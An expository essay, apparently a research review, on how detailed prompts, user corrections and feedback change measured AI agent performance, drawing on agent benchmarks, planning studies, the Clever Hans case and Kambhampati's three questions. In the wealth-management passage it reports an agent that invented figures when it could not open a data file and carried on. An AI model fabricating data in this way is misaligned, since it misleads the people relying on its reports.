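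An agent may also know a method but not think to use it. One model might need only the name of the Holstein–Primakoff expansion to recall the rest, while another might need every formula. If the full prompt contains both the name and the formulas, the guidance gap is the same for both models. A series of prompts that each add slightly more help would distinguish the two models, provided that the hints did not mix method with missing facts. The difference matters because a developer can fix poor recall with a short reminder in the product, but cannot add a missing skill that way.

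The hardest case is an agent that chooses a reasonable method different from the questioner's. Suppose an agent is asked for the effect of the new train timetable, with no advice on method. It uses weather records to estimate what the delays would have been under the old timetable, instead of using the lines that kept it, and gets 1.3 minutes. A grader that expects 1 minute would fail it. Adding the sentence about the unchanged lines to the prompt would raise the score, but only because the agent would then choose the same method as the person who wrote the answer.

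Research tasks carry this risk because competent people do not always get the same number. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculations in their 15 source studies, their results sometimes differed from the published values, mostly because the papers had left out some of the inputs. They accept a range of answers for many quantities, and an expert reviewed every task for clarity and fair scoring. They also corrected several cases where the grader had rejected correct work, but acknowledge that others may remain. A stricter check would be to give the reduced prompt to a second expert who has never seen the full one, and run that expert's answer through the grader. If the expert's answer fails, the agent's failure on the same prompt is not evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

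## When more detailed instructions change little or do harm

Guidance can lower a score, as the engineers' advice did in Buildrix, so scores from guided prompts are not a reliable upper limit on what an agent can do. In several other experiments, extra detail made no measurable difference to the share of tasks that agents completed, and in two it apparently did harm. Detail may fail to help because the agent would have taken the same steps without it, or because the agent could not have done the task however well someone explained it.

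### A clause about a button

Lovin and Wallsten concluded from their broadband experiment that wording matters much less than the difficulty of the task. They ran four prompts 25 times on each of six models, except that one model retired before the last prompt. Two of these were the requests for Iowa's most recent fibre data, an "exact" one that names the "Download" button and a "vague" one that does not. These percentages of runs were complete successes:

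| Model | Button named | Button not named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 80 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 | 4 | 20 |
| Claude 4 | 76 | 84 |
| Claude 4.5 | 72 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 76 | 52 |
| Average | 52 | 46 |

The other two prompts were harder, and no run fully succeeded at either. One asked for "all the fiber data for Iowa", and the other asked how many locations had gained fibre each year between December 2022 and December 2024.

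In their regression, the vaguer wording lowered the probability of success by an estimated 8.6 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.214. If the wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time. The estimate is larger than the 6-point drop in the table because it applies to a run with roughly even odds of success. This result doesn't show that the wording has no effect. The standard error they report gives a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 5, so the true effect could be larger than the 13-point drop in CompMat-Bench's workflows.

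The experiment also removed very little detail from the prompt. Apart from a small difference in the web address, the two prompts differ by one clause about a button that any visitor to the page can see. An agent that can use a website would probably have made the right decision about the button without that clause.

OpenAI's model is the apparent exception, with 20 successes when the prompt named the button and 11 when it did not. Chance would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time for a single model, but there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of six models would show it. Most of the drop came from runs where the agent downloaded the right file and then carried on, for example by opening it, which did not count as complete success. This happened in 5 runs with the exact prompt and 10 with the vague one. If we count every run that obtained the right file, the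 vague prompt did slightly better across the six models, with at least 87 percent against 81. The clause about the button may have helped OpenAI's agent recognise when it was finished, but it didn't help the agents in general find the file.

The results from the two harder prompts do not show whether guidance matters on hard tasks, because a score of zero cannot fall. To test that, Lovin and Wallsten would have needed to write full directions for one of those tasks and see whether the score rose. Some kinds of detail do matter. With the dated prompt, Claude 4.5 downloaded all three years in every run, although it had never downloaded the older files when asked for "all" the data. It then kept repeating the downloads and never reached the analysis, so its score stayed at zero.

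Lovin and Wallsten suspect that the only reliable way to get the earlier years is to list every data release in the prompt. That would remove much of the benefit of automation, because a user who has looked up every release has already done much of the work. Lovin and Wallsten could do the "all data" task in 55 seconds, while the agents worked for about seven minutes and failed. They did not test a prompt that lists every release, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the models' scores are now mainly of historical interest.

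### The same phone tasks with and without a route

A larger experiment varied the instructions much more. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used GraceBench to test eleven models on 169 tasks in ten mobile apps on real Android phones. Each task had two instructions. The concise one stated the goal and any necessary constraints, while the detailed one gave step-by-step directions that a person had confirmed would work. Agents could take up to 15 actions per attempt.

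This gave 1,859 pairs of runs, each with the same model and task. Agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones, a difference of less than one percentage point. The 95 percent interval runs from about 4 points in favour of concise instructions to 2 points in favour of detailed ones, which rules out a large average benefit from the extra detail. The pairs divide like this:

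| | Concise run succeeded | Concise run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed run succeeded | 426 | 213 |
| Detailed run failed | 229 | 991 |

In 442 pairs, nearly a quarter of the total, the agent succeeded with one instruction and failed with the other. The more detailed instruction gained 213 successes and lost 229, so the two success totals are almost equal. Chance alone could produce these results, so they don't establish that detail rescued some runs and ruined others. Suppose the wording made no difference, and that in 884 of the pairs the agent had an even chance of success on every attempt, while in each of the rest it always succeeded or always failed. We would then expect one success and one failure in half of the 884 pairs, which is 442.

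Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, but a live app can still show different content or a pop-up on the next attempt. Running the concise instruction twice would show how often identical prompts produce different outcomes. Only a higher rate of differences between the concise and detailed instructions would be evidence that the wording mattered.

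The results for single models are a little more informative. On average, each model solved about 40 tasks with only one of the two kinds of instructions, so chance would typically move a model's total by about six tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 more tasks with detailed instructions, which is hard to attribute to luck, even allowing for its being the most extreme of eleven models. GUI-Owl, a small model built for operating screens, solved 12 fewer, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 108 either way.

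With detailed instructions, a smaller share of the agents' actions left the valid routes, and the agents completed more of the required steps. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74 percent of those steps with detailed instructions and 63 percent with concise ones, but it didn't solve any more tasks. Looping was common in failed runs with both kinds of instructions. In about 65 percent of those runs, the agent repeated itself for a stretch without making progress. An agent may keep pressing a button that has no effect even when it has correctly identified the screen it needs to reach.

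Programmers' standing instructions to coding agents show a similar pattern. Many software projects include a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the code and how to work on it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without these files. Files written by a language model lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 2 points on another, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. All of these differences could be due to chance. The agents generally followed the files, which led them to explore and test more, and the model-written files raised the cost by at least 20 percent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness in three Python projects, although its sample was too small to rule out a gain of several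 points.

A likely reason is that a coding agent can read the code itself, so an overview mostly repeats what it would find anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the project's other documentation lacks, such as an unusual convention. In terms of the four-premise argument, the questioner has written down many decisions, but few that the agent would have got wrong.

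### Failures of choice and failures of execution

CompMat-Bench's distinction between wrong choices and faulty execution is useful here if execution also covers problems such as being unable to log in to a system or losing track of finished work. Guidance on method can correct a wrong choice, but a clearer description of what a message should contain will not enable an agent to send it if the agent cannot send messages.

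In a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) gave an agent based on GPT-4o twelve tasks that a financial adviser's assistant might do. The agent worked in a simulated office with client records, a file store, a chat program and a task tracker. Each task had a brief prompt and a detailed one, and the grader checked several points per task, such as whether the total was correct and whether the file was in the right folder.

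With detailed prompts, the agent passed 34 of the 49 checks, up from 24, and fully completed four tasks instead of two. The average pass rate rose from about 57 to 82 percent in the nine tasks that mainly involved finding and analysing data, but stayed at about 36 percent in the three hardest tasks, which also required the agent to communicate or coordinate with other people.

Two of those hard tasks were arranging a meeting and telling colleagues about the quarter's results. The agent often did the analysis correctly and then failed to send the chat message or mark the task as done. The detailed prompts told it what to deliver and where, but it still did not send the messages. In the simple model, the guidance did not change e, the chance of flawless execution.

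The gains on the other nine tasks also came from more than better choices. One task was to compare each beneficiary's share of a trust in the client records with the share in the trust deed. The brief prompt already named both sources. The detailed prompt added the location of local copies, a five-step procedure, an extra column in the output and an instruction to upload the result. It therefore combined guidance on method with specification and information about access. Milsom attributes most of the improvement to access. On a task to add up a client's assets, for example, the agent given the brief prompt never opened the three files it needed and passed one of five checks. With the detailed prompt, it passed all five.

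When the agent could not open the file containing the real data, it sometimes invented figures and carried on. A tester who saw only the final number might mistake this for bad financial reasoning. Telling the agent where to find a copy fixed the problem, so instructions can fix an access problem when the agent lacks only information. Instructions rarely helped when an upload or a chat message failed for technical reasons.

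Not all the remaining failures were technical. The agent applied tax bands incorrectly with both prompts, making different mistakes each time. The hardest group had only three tasks and the model dates from 2024, so the 36 percent is a rough measure of where that agent got stuck and weak evidence about current agents.

Puzzles give a clearer example of failed execution, because an experimenter can supply the whole method. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for ten disks takes 1,023 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models failed at about the same point whether or not the prompt contained the algorithm. The published reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15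 disks, and they nearly always got it right. They evidently knew the method but could not write out thousands of moves without a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that this kind of failure comes from small random errors that accumulate. Even with an explicit algorithm in the prompt, accuracy fell as the task grew longer, in the way this explanation predicts. As with the block-stacking puzzles, an agent that can run code avoids most of this problem.

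This is compatible with the results from CompMat-Bench and ASI-Bench, where guidance seemed to help mainly with execution. Execution there included many small decisions, which a detailed procedure can settle, but such a procedure cannot prevent a mistake that involves no decision, such as losing count halfway through a list.

### Rules that hold back stronger models

In the experiments so far, unhelpful detail mostly wasted effort. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, argues that rules which help a weaker model can make a stronger one worse, an effect the paper calls the Prompting Inversion. It compares three prompts on school arithmetic problems. One is the question alone, another adds "Let's think step-by-step", and the last tells the model to be "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" that uses only the numbers and relationships given and no outside common sense.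 The percentages of correct answers were:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.0 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.4 |
| Strict rules | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.0 |

In Khan's terms, the strict rules were a guardrail for GPT-4o but became handcuffs for GPT-5. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. With 16 invitations and bags at $2 each, the answer is $24. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18. Under the strict rules, it kept to the stated figure. GPT-5 did not need this protection, and the ban on common sense sometimes made its readings far too literal. When a lemonade seller charged "the same price" on Tuesday as on Monday, GPT-5 responded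 that this might mean the same total takings and gave no answer.

The evidence for harm is reasonable but narrow. On the full set, GPT-5 made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But it also made 79 errors with no added text, so the rules did harm only compared with the lighter prompt. The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weaker because it rests on four problems out of 100. Khan ran each prompt once per problem, and all three models came from the same developer.

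The explanation is less certain than the scores. Khan's classification of GPT-5's errors under the rules covers only three wrong answers, and in one of them the quoted working reaches 15, although the paper gives the model's answer as 12. The rules were also bad advice for word problems, which rely on ordinary knowledge of how people talk, so a long prompt with better advice might have done no harm.

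*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a similar effect on much harder problems. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Land's system collected up to 29 attempts at each puzzle from several models, then had a model compare them and choose two answers. It solved 72.9 percent of the puzzles in the official evaluation, compared with 54.2 percent for the best single model on the leaderboard at the time.

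While building it, Land tried telling the models to identify objects and then describe how they change, to work through named stages, or to look for common patterns such as symmetry. Land reports that more prescriptive prompts gave worse results on the hardest puzzles. In the final prompt, Land describes the task in a few sentences and asks for an explanation and a completed grid, but doesn't tell the models how to find the rule.

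Land proposes two mechanisms. One is a "compliance tax on reasoning": a model that has to follow a template uses part of its effort on the template instead of the puzzle. The other is reduced variety. If all 29 attempts follow the same procedure, they are more likely to make the same mistake. In one puzzle, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, and the system succeeded because it picked the only correct attempt. This second mechanism matters much less for an agent that gets only one attempt.

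The paper gives no scores for the rejected prompts, so readers can't tell how large the harm was or whether it would appear again in a repeat test. A full run cost about $2,400, and Land made most of these comparisons informally during development. The experience of someone who built a very good system is some evidence, but much weaker than a controlled test.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) is a controlled test of one part of the proposed compliance tax. It measured the effect of telling agents to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. With this instruction, the six models tested used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens, and their success rate went from 96.5 to 95.2 percent. Repeating the task description word for word added almost no work, so the increase came from what the instruction asked for, not from the length of the prompt. The success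 rate was already so high that the experiment could hardly have shown a large gain, but it does show how much extra work an unnecessary instruction can cause.

### When a guided score is too low

The simple model of decisions can also show why the same advice might help one agent and harm another. In the earlier version, the questioner's decisions were always right. If each one is instead right with probability q, and the agent always obeys, then fixing k of n decisions changes the chance of success from p^n to q^k × p^(n−k). The advice therefore helps agents whose p is below q and harms those whose p is above it.

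Take the five timetable decisions again, with the prompt settling three of them and each piece of advice right 90 percent of the time:

| Agent's chance of getting each decision right | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The weaker agent gains 14 points and the stronger one loses 12. The stronger agent reasons as well as before, but it loses points because it replaces its own decisions with slightly worse ones from the instructions. An agent that ignored bad advice would lose less, but the agents in Buildrix and in the study of context files mostly followed their instructions.

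This fits a result for Qwen3-4B, a small model. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), adding relevant instructions raised its score on a multi-turn tool-use test from 22.9 to 37.5, while repeating the original prompt to reach the same length raised it only to 23.6. The person writing a prompt can easily know more than a small model about when to call a tool, but is less likely to improve on a model that already does this well.

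A detailed prompt can therefore make a strong model look weaker than it is. This matters most when a test is meant to find the limit of what a model can do, for instance before its release. If a tester reuses prompts that helped last year's model on the next one, the results may not show all of the improvement. Grading against a reference answer that comes from the questioner's own method would also hide the loss.

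Running both versions of the prompt would reveal some of this, but taking the better of the two results introduces another bias. In GraceBench, agents succeeded with at least one of the two instructions in 868 of the 1,859 pairs, or 47 percent, compared with about 35 percent for either instruction alone. Some of that increase may come from tasks that suit one kind of instruction, and some from having two attempts. A fair comparison would also give the agent two attempts with the same prompt.

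## Chat: correction by a user who knows the answer

In a conversation, asking for another attempt takes only a few words, so a user can deliver over several turns what a detailed prompt delivers at once. Suppose the rail analyst sends the fully specified timetable request, with no advice on method, and the agent answers "2 minutes". The analyst happens to know that the answer is 1, and might reply in any of these ways:

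| Possible reply | What the user contributes |
|---|---|
| "Subtract the change on the lines that kept the old timetable." | New information, in this case the method |
| "Some of that improvement had nothing to do with the timetable." | Pointing at an error |
| "That's not right. Try again." | Deciding when to stop |

The first reply is the same method guidance as before, sent one turn later. The second tells the agent where the mistake is but leaves it to find the fix. The third contains nothing about trains, but the analyst still uses knowledge of the answer, because they will keep sending this reply until the agent answers "1 minute".

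New information from the user can also help specify the task. For example, the analyst might write "Sorry, I only meant weekday trains". The agent had no way of knowing this, so the correction does not make it look more capable than it is.

Correcting an agent takes less work than guiding it in advance, because the user only has to fix the mistakes it makes. In the simple model of decisions, an agent that gets each of five decisions right 80 percent of the time makes an average of one mistake per task. A user who can spot and fix every mistake supplies about one decision per task, while someone writing a prompt has to supply all five because they can't predict which ones the agent will get wrong. Alone, the agent succeeds 33 percent of the time, and with these corrections it always succeeds. Anyone reading the conversations would see that the agent made most of the decisions itself, and might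 conclude that it can nearly do the task unaided.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In his book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse on each kind of question, both with questioners who knew the answer and with questioners who didn't. For addition, the trainer whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum.

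| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Find a named word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Hans was watching the questioner. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did this involuntarily, and even close observers missed it. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89 percent of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and about 6 percent of 35 when he could not.

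Hans's questioners told him only when to stop tapping, without giving him any arithmetic or pointing out errors. That was enough for him to answer correctly, because a horse that keeps tapping will eventually reach any number.

### Kambhampati's three questions

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, applied this story to language models in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. He argued that when a person prompts a model repeatedly, the model may only be guessing while the person, who can tell right answers from wrong ones, unintentionally steers it to the right one. The credit for the result then belongs to the person. He also doubted that repeated prompting helps much when the person doesn't know the answer and can't check it.

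Kambhampati asks three questions about any repeated prompting:

1. Does a person write the replies, or does a program?
2. Who certifies that the final answer is correct?
3. Do the replies add knowledge of the problem, or do they only urge the model to try again?

The first question matters because anyone can inspect the rule behind a program's replies, while a person may reveal more than they realise. The second is about stopping, and the third covers both new information and pointing out errors. A conversation can pass on the third question and still fail on the second, as Hans did.

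The comparison with Hans is unfair to language models in one respect, because a user could hardly get a model to write a correct proof of several pages just by saying "no" to wrong ones. How much credit the user deserves depends on how often the model would have been right anyway, and on how hard it is to recognise a right answer.

### The 2023 planning study

Kambhampati's view drew on his group's experiments with planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues first gave GPT-4 one attempt at each problem, with one solved example in the prompt. They then took 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and let it revise each plan up to 15 times, using feedback from an automatic verifier, a program that checks a plan against the rules and reports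 any errors.

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | Failed problems solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle | 206 of 600 (34%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Logistics, moving packages by truck and plane | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions | 26 of 600 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The two percentages in each row have different denominators. If the 50 problems were typical of all the failures, GPT-4 and the verifier together would have solved about 88 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 74 percent of the logistics ones. Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone averaged about 12 percent across the domains.

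Because a program wrote the replies and checked the plans, no person could steer the model by accident. But the replies gave GPT-4 new information by naming the faulty step, and the model got many more attempts. The experiment had no condition in which the program replied only "wrong, try again", so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the error reports rather than the extra attempts.

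The study also tested 97 people, of whom 48 saw a plan suggested by GPT-4 before solving a Blocksworld problem and 49 worked without one. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort, and three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion as correct. The participants did not converse with the model, so the experiment didn't measure how much people steer a model in chat. Kambhampati's point about steering was an argument about other researchers' work.

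These scores are out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 much harder problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, where the 2023 study had used at most five. Without tools or feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best specialised planning program they tested solved 234. When they replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Their prompt gave mild guidance on method, in the form of a checklist of common pitfalls. But in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) supplied only the rules and one solved example, and Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for some puzzles with over 100 goal blocks.

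*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on PlanBench, a benchmark from the 2023 group. Gemini-3-flash alone averaged 97 percent, including on disguised problems. Adding an elaborate planning system changed its score by 0.1 points but raised GPT-5-mini's from 77 to 92 percent. So Kambhampati's conclusion that language models cannot plan no longer holds, but his three questions apply to any model on any task it sometimes gets wrong.

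### What it is worth to know when to stop

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of problem correctly 30 percent of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that its first five tries are all wrong is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. A user who recognises a correct answer and tries up to five times will therefore get one about 83 percent of the time.

A user who cannot recognise a correct answer gains nothing from the extra tries. The answer they keep has a 30 percent chance of being right, whether it is the first, the fifth or the one that sounds best, provided that right answers don't sound better than wrong ones. Both users can send the same messages, with no hints in them, so the 53-point difference comes entirely from what the first user knows.

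Most users fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a user always accepts a right answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one too, and gives up after five tries:

| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Chance of ending with a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even fairly poor judgement raises the score a good deal. But the user in the third row also ends about 35 percent of conversations believing a wrong answer.

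*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* tested this effect on graph colouring, in which the solver must colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, gave GPT-4 100 such problems, and varied who checked the answers and what the checker said:

| Procedure | Problems solved (of 100) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16 |
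| A program checks, and says only that the answer is wrong | About 40 |
| A program checks, and lists one error or all of them | About 40 |
| 15 separate answers with no conversation, and a program picks out any correct one | 40 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 1 |

The content of the feedback made no significant difference, and GPT-4 did just as well without any conversation. Nearly all the benefit came from having many tries and a reliable judge. When GPT-4 was the judge, it produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the problems but never identified one as correct. In 39 of those cases, it reported clashes that did not exist and moved on to a wrong answer. The remaining colouring counted as correct only because it was the last answer allowed.

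If GPT-4 had a 16 percent chance on every independent try, 15 tries should have solved about 93 of the 100 problems, but they solved only 40. GPT-4 evidently had a fair chance on some of the graphs and almost none on others. When the chance varies like this between problems, applying the formula to the average chance overestimates how much extra tries help. In the extreme case, a model that always solves the same 30 percent of problems and never solves the rest stays at 30 percent however often the user asks.

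A bare "no" can also give an agent information by ruling out an answer. On a question with two options, it reveals the right one. The obvious ways to analyse the timetable data give 2, 0 or 1, so an agent told "no" twice has only one answer left to try. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, found that telling a model its answer was wrong brought small and uneven gains, and attributes some of them to ruling out answers in this way.

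### When pointing at the error helps

Newer experiments separate feedback from extra attempts more carefully. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave the model Qwen3.6-27B 167 hard mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The model had already failed each problem once. It then got four separate tries, and a problem counted as solved if any try passed:

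| Added to the problem | Solved (of 167) |
|---|---|
| Only a request for a correct, complete proof | 45 |
| The model's failed proof | 18 |
| The failed proof and an error message from a different problem | 26 or 27 |
| The failed proof and its own error message | 40 |

When the model could see its failed proof, the true error message helped much more than an irrelevant one. Most of this benefit came from failed proofs written for an outdated version of Lean, where the message flagged the old notation. But the message only made up for the harm from showing the failed proof, which the model copied exactly in about 17 percent of its tries. Asking again without the failed proof or the error worked at least as well. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 34 of 137 problems when asked this way and 12 when it saw both. Comparing only the second and fourth rows would make it seem that the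 feedback more than doubled the score.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) likewise found that small programming models did better with fresh attempts than with feedback from tests. But *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) found that feedback beat independent restarts when models wrote plans for situations where actions have chance outcomes. Most of these studies used small models, and larger ones may make better use of corrections.

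Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, came close to separating all three of a user's contributions. They used the 8-puzzle, in which the solver slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid, and did not let the models run code. After a failure, a model got up to three more tries under one of three conditions: no feedback, a description of its error, or that description plus the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking did best when also given the length, and its success rate rose from 30 to 68 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did best with no feedback, each reaching 18 percent.

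Even "no feedback" helped the model considerably here, because a program found the last legal position the model had reached, discarded everything after it, and presented that position as a new puzzle. A chat user does the same by writing "the first half is fine, continue from there", but has to be able to spot where the mistake began.

### Twelve turns of vague and targeted feedback

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (September 2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran 12-turn conversations in which the replies did not depend on what the model had answered. They tested four models on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and difficult mathematics. Some conversations used only vague replies, such as "improve it" or "refine it". Others used a targeted reply, such as a request to make an idea more practical, make code faster, or explain each step of a solution in more detail.

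In mathematics, asking for more detail worked far better than the other requests. By the last turn, Claude Sonnet 4 got 76 percent of answers correct and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 82 percent. Llama reached only about 34 percent with "improve it" and at most 22 percent when asked for an alternative method. In programming, the models did best at the beginning. When asked for speed, Claude passed the tests 90 percent of the time with its first answers, but the strong models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. With vague replies, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

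The collapse in programming probably exaggerates what happens in real chats. On each turn, the model saw only its own previous answer and the new instruction, so it could lose track of the original task. A model told to make code faster may easily break a requirement if it isn't shown what the code is for. Llama's mathematics score rose so much from its first-turn average of 7 percent that the result is worth checking again, since Gemini graded the answers.

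Any user could ask for more detail, because the request requires no knowledge of the particular problem. Its success suggests that some of the improvement in conversation comes from the model. But the results also depend heavily on when the user stops. Llama produced a correct answer to 46 of the 50 mathematics problems at some point in its conversations, but its last answers were right only about 40 percent of the time. In programming, a user who could recognise working code would have stopped at the first turn, while one who couldn't might have kept asking for improvements until the code no longer worked.

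### Measuring what the user and the agent achieve together

Many people who use models in conversation cannot say exactly what they want until they have seen a draft. It is therefore fair to measure the quality of what the user and model produce together, as long as the user's effort is measured too. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) proposes plotting that quality against the user's effort, which a tester might count in rounds of conversation or in the amount of text the user has to read. With a good collaborator, the result keeps improving as the user puts in more effort. The paper also calculates how much quality would be lost if a frustrated user gave up after several rounds without progress.

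They tried this on travel planning, with GPT-4o playing a user who had private preferences. Gains levelled off after about five rounds. These are the scores, from 0 to 1, for the simpler of their two agent designs:

| Model | Working alone | With the user, last draft | With the user, best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.441 | 0.450 |
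| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.496 | 0.534 |

Three of these agents gained little or nothing from the conversation, or did worse. Shen and colleagues measure overall quality by the best draft, which assumes that somebody recognises which draft is best. For Llama, conversation appears to add about 5 points by that measure but only 1 point if the user keeps the last draft. The simulated user may also behave differently from real travellers, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

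Effort is an incomplete measure of what the user contributes. An expert who writes "Subtract the change on the other lines" has made about the same effort, by word count, as a beginner who writes "Are you sure this is right?" A joint score is therefore most informative when it is reported along with what the users knew. A rail company can then use it to learn what its analysts can achieve with the agent, which may be what the company wants to find out.

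### From chat to unattended work

A joint score does not reliably show how well the agent will work unsupervised. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of success on each try at each of 100 tasks. If an expert rejects every wrong answer and allows up to five independent tries per task, about 83 tasks succeed, and the expert knows which ones failed. If the same model runs overnight with one try per task, it returns about 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and the user has to work out which are right. On long tasks, a user in a chat can also correct an early mistake before the agent builds on it.

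The difference shrinks if the agent can check its own work. An agent that writes proofs can run Lean, and one that repairs software can often run tests, so either can try five times and keep an answer that passes. No such program exists for the timetable question. To predict how an agent will perform unattended, a tester therefore has to measure both how often it produces a right answer and how well it recognises one.

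Pfungst's control of using questioners who do not know the answer also works for chat. A tester can give the same tasks to users who have the answer and users who do not, and compare the results. Everyone else in contact with the agent must also not know the answer. When Pfungst asked Hans which day of the week certain dates fell on, without knowing the answers himself, the horse got 4 of 14 right, but its keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers. Similarly, if the chat window shows whether an answer has passed, users can relay that information to the agent. An expert who does not have the answer may still see that a result is implausible, so the users in the test should know about as much as the people who will use the agent.

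Scripted replies remove accidental hints, but the script can still depend on the correct answer. If a program writes "try again" only after wrong answers, the agent always stops as soon as it is right. To avoid this, the tester can send the same reply after every answer, right or wrong, for a fixed number of turns, and grade the last answer. This also shows whether the agent abandons correct answers under pressure. Scripts that generate hints need closer inspection. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a fixed prompt tells a second model that a student's answer is incorrect and asks for a short hint that does not reveal the right one. The hints still vary, and any of them could contain the method for solving the problem.

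The most practical control for ordinary conversations with real users is a log of what each user message added. For each message, the tester records whether the user supplied a specification, a fact or a method, pointed out an error, or only rejected the answer, and whether the agent's next answer was right. The log should also include the score after the first answer and who decided to end the conversation. The tester can then rerun the task with the logged facts and methods in the opening prompt, leaving out one at a time, to find out which ones the agent needed.

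## How much people guided reported AI discoveries

A tester can repeat a benchmark task without the guidance, but a laboratory that announces a discovery has usually run the search only one way. To judge how much people helped, readers need to see the prompts, the logs of what the agents did, and some account of what those people already knew.

### Repeats in the DNA of a virus

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a gene for a partner protein, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like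 repeats* (2026) that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search began with one prompt. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a Chinese news report, it asked Claude to look through a large collection of DNA sequences for new reverse transcriptases worth attention. Anthropic's post and technical report, with press accounts of them, divide the work like this:

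| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing reverse transcriptases as the enzymes to survey | People |
| Collecting about 200,000 of them, then narrowing these to 3,500 candidate systems and finally to 20 | Agents |
| Noticing the row of repeats | One agent |
| Reviewing the agents' written reports | People |
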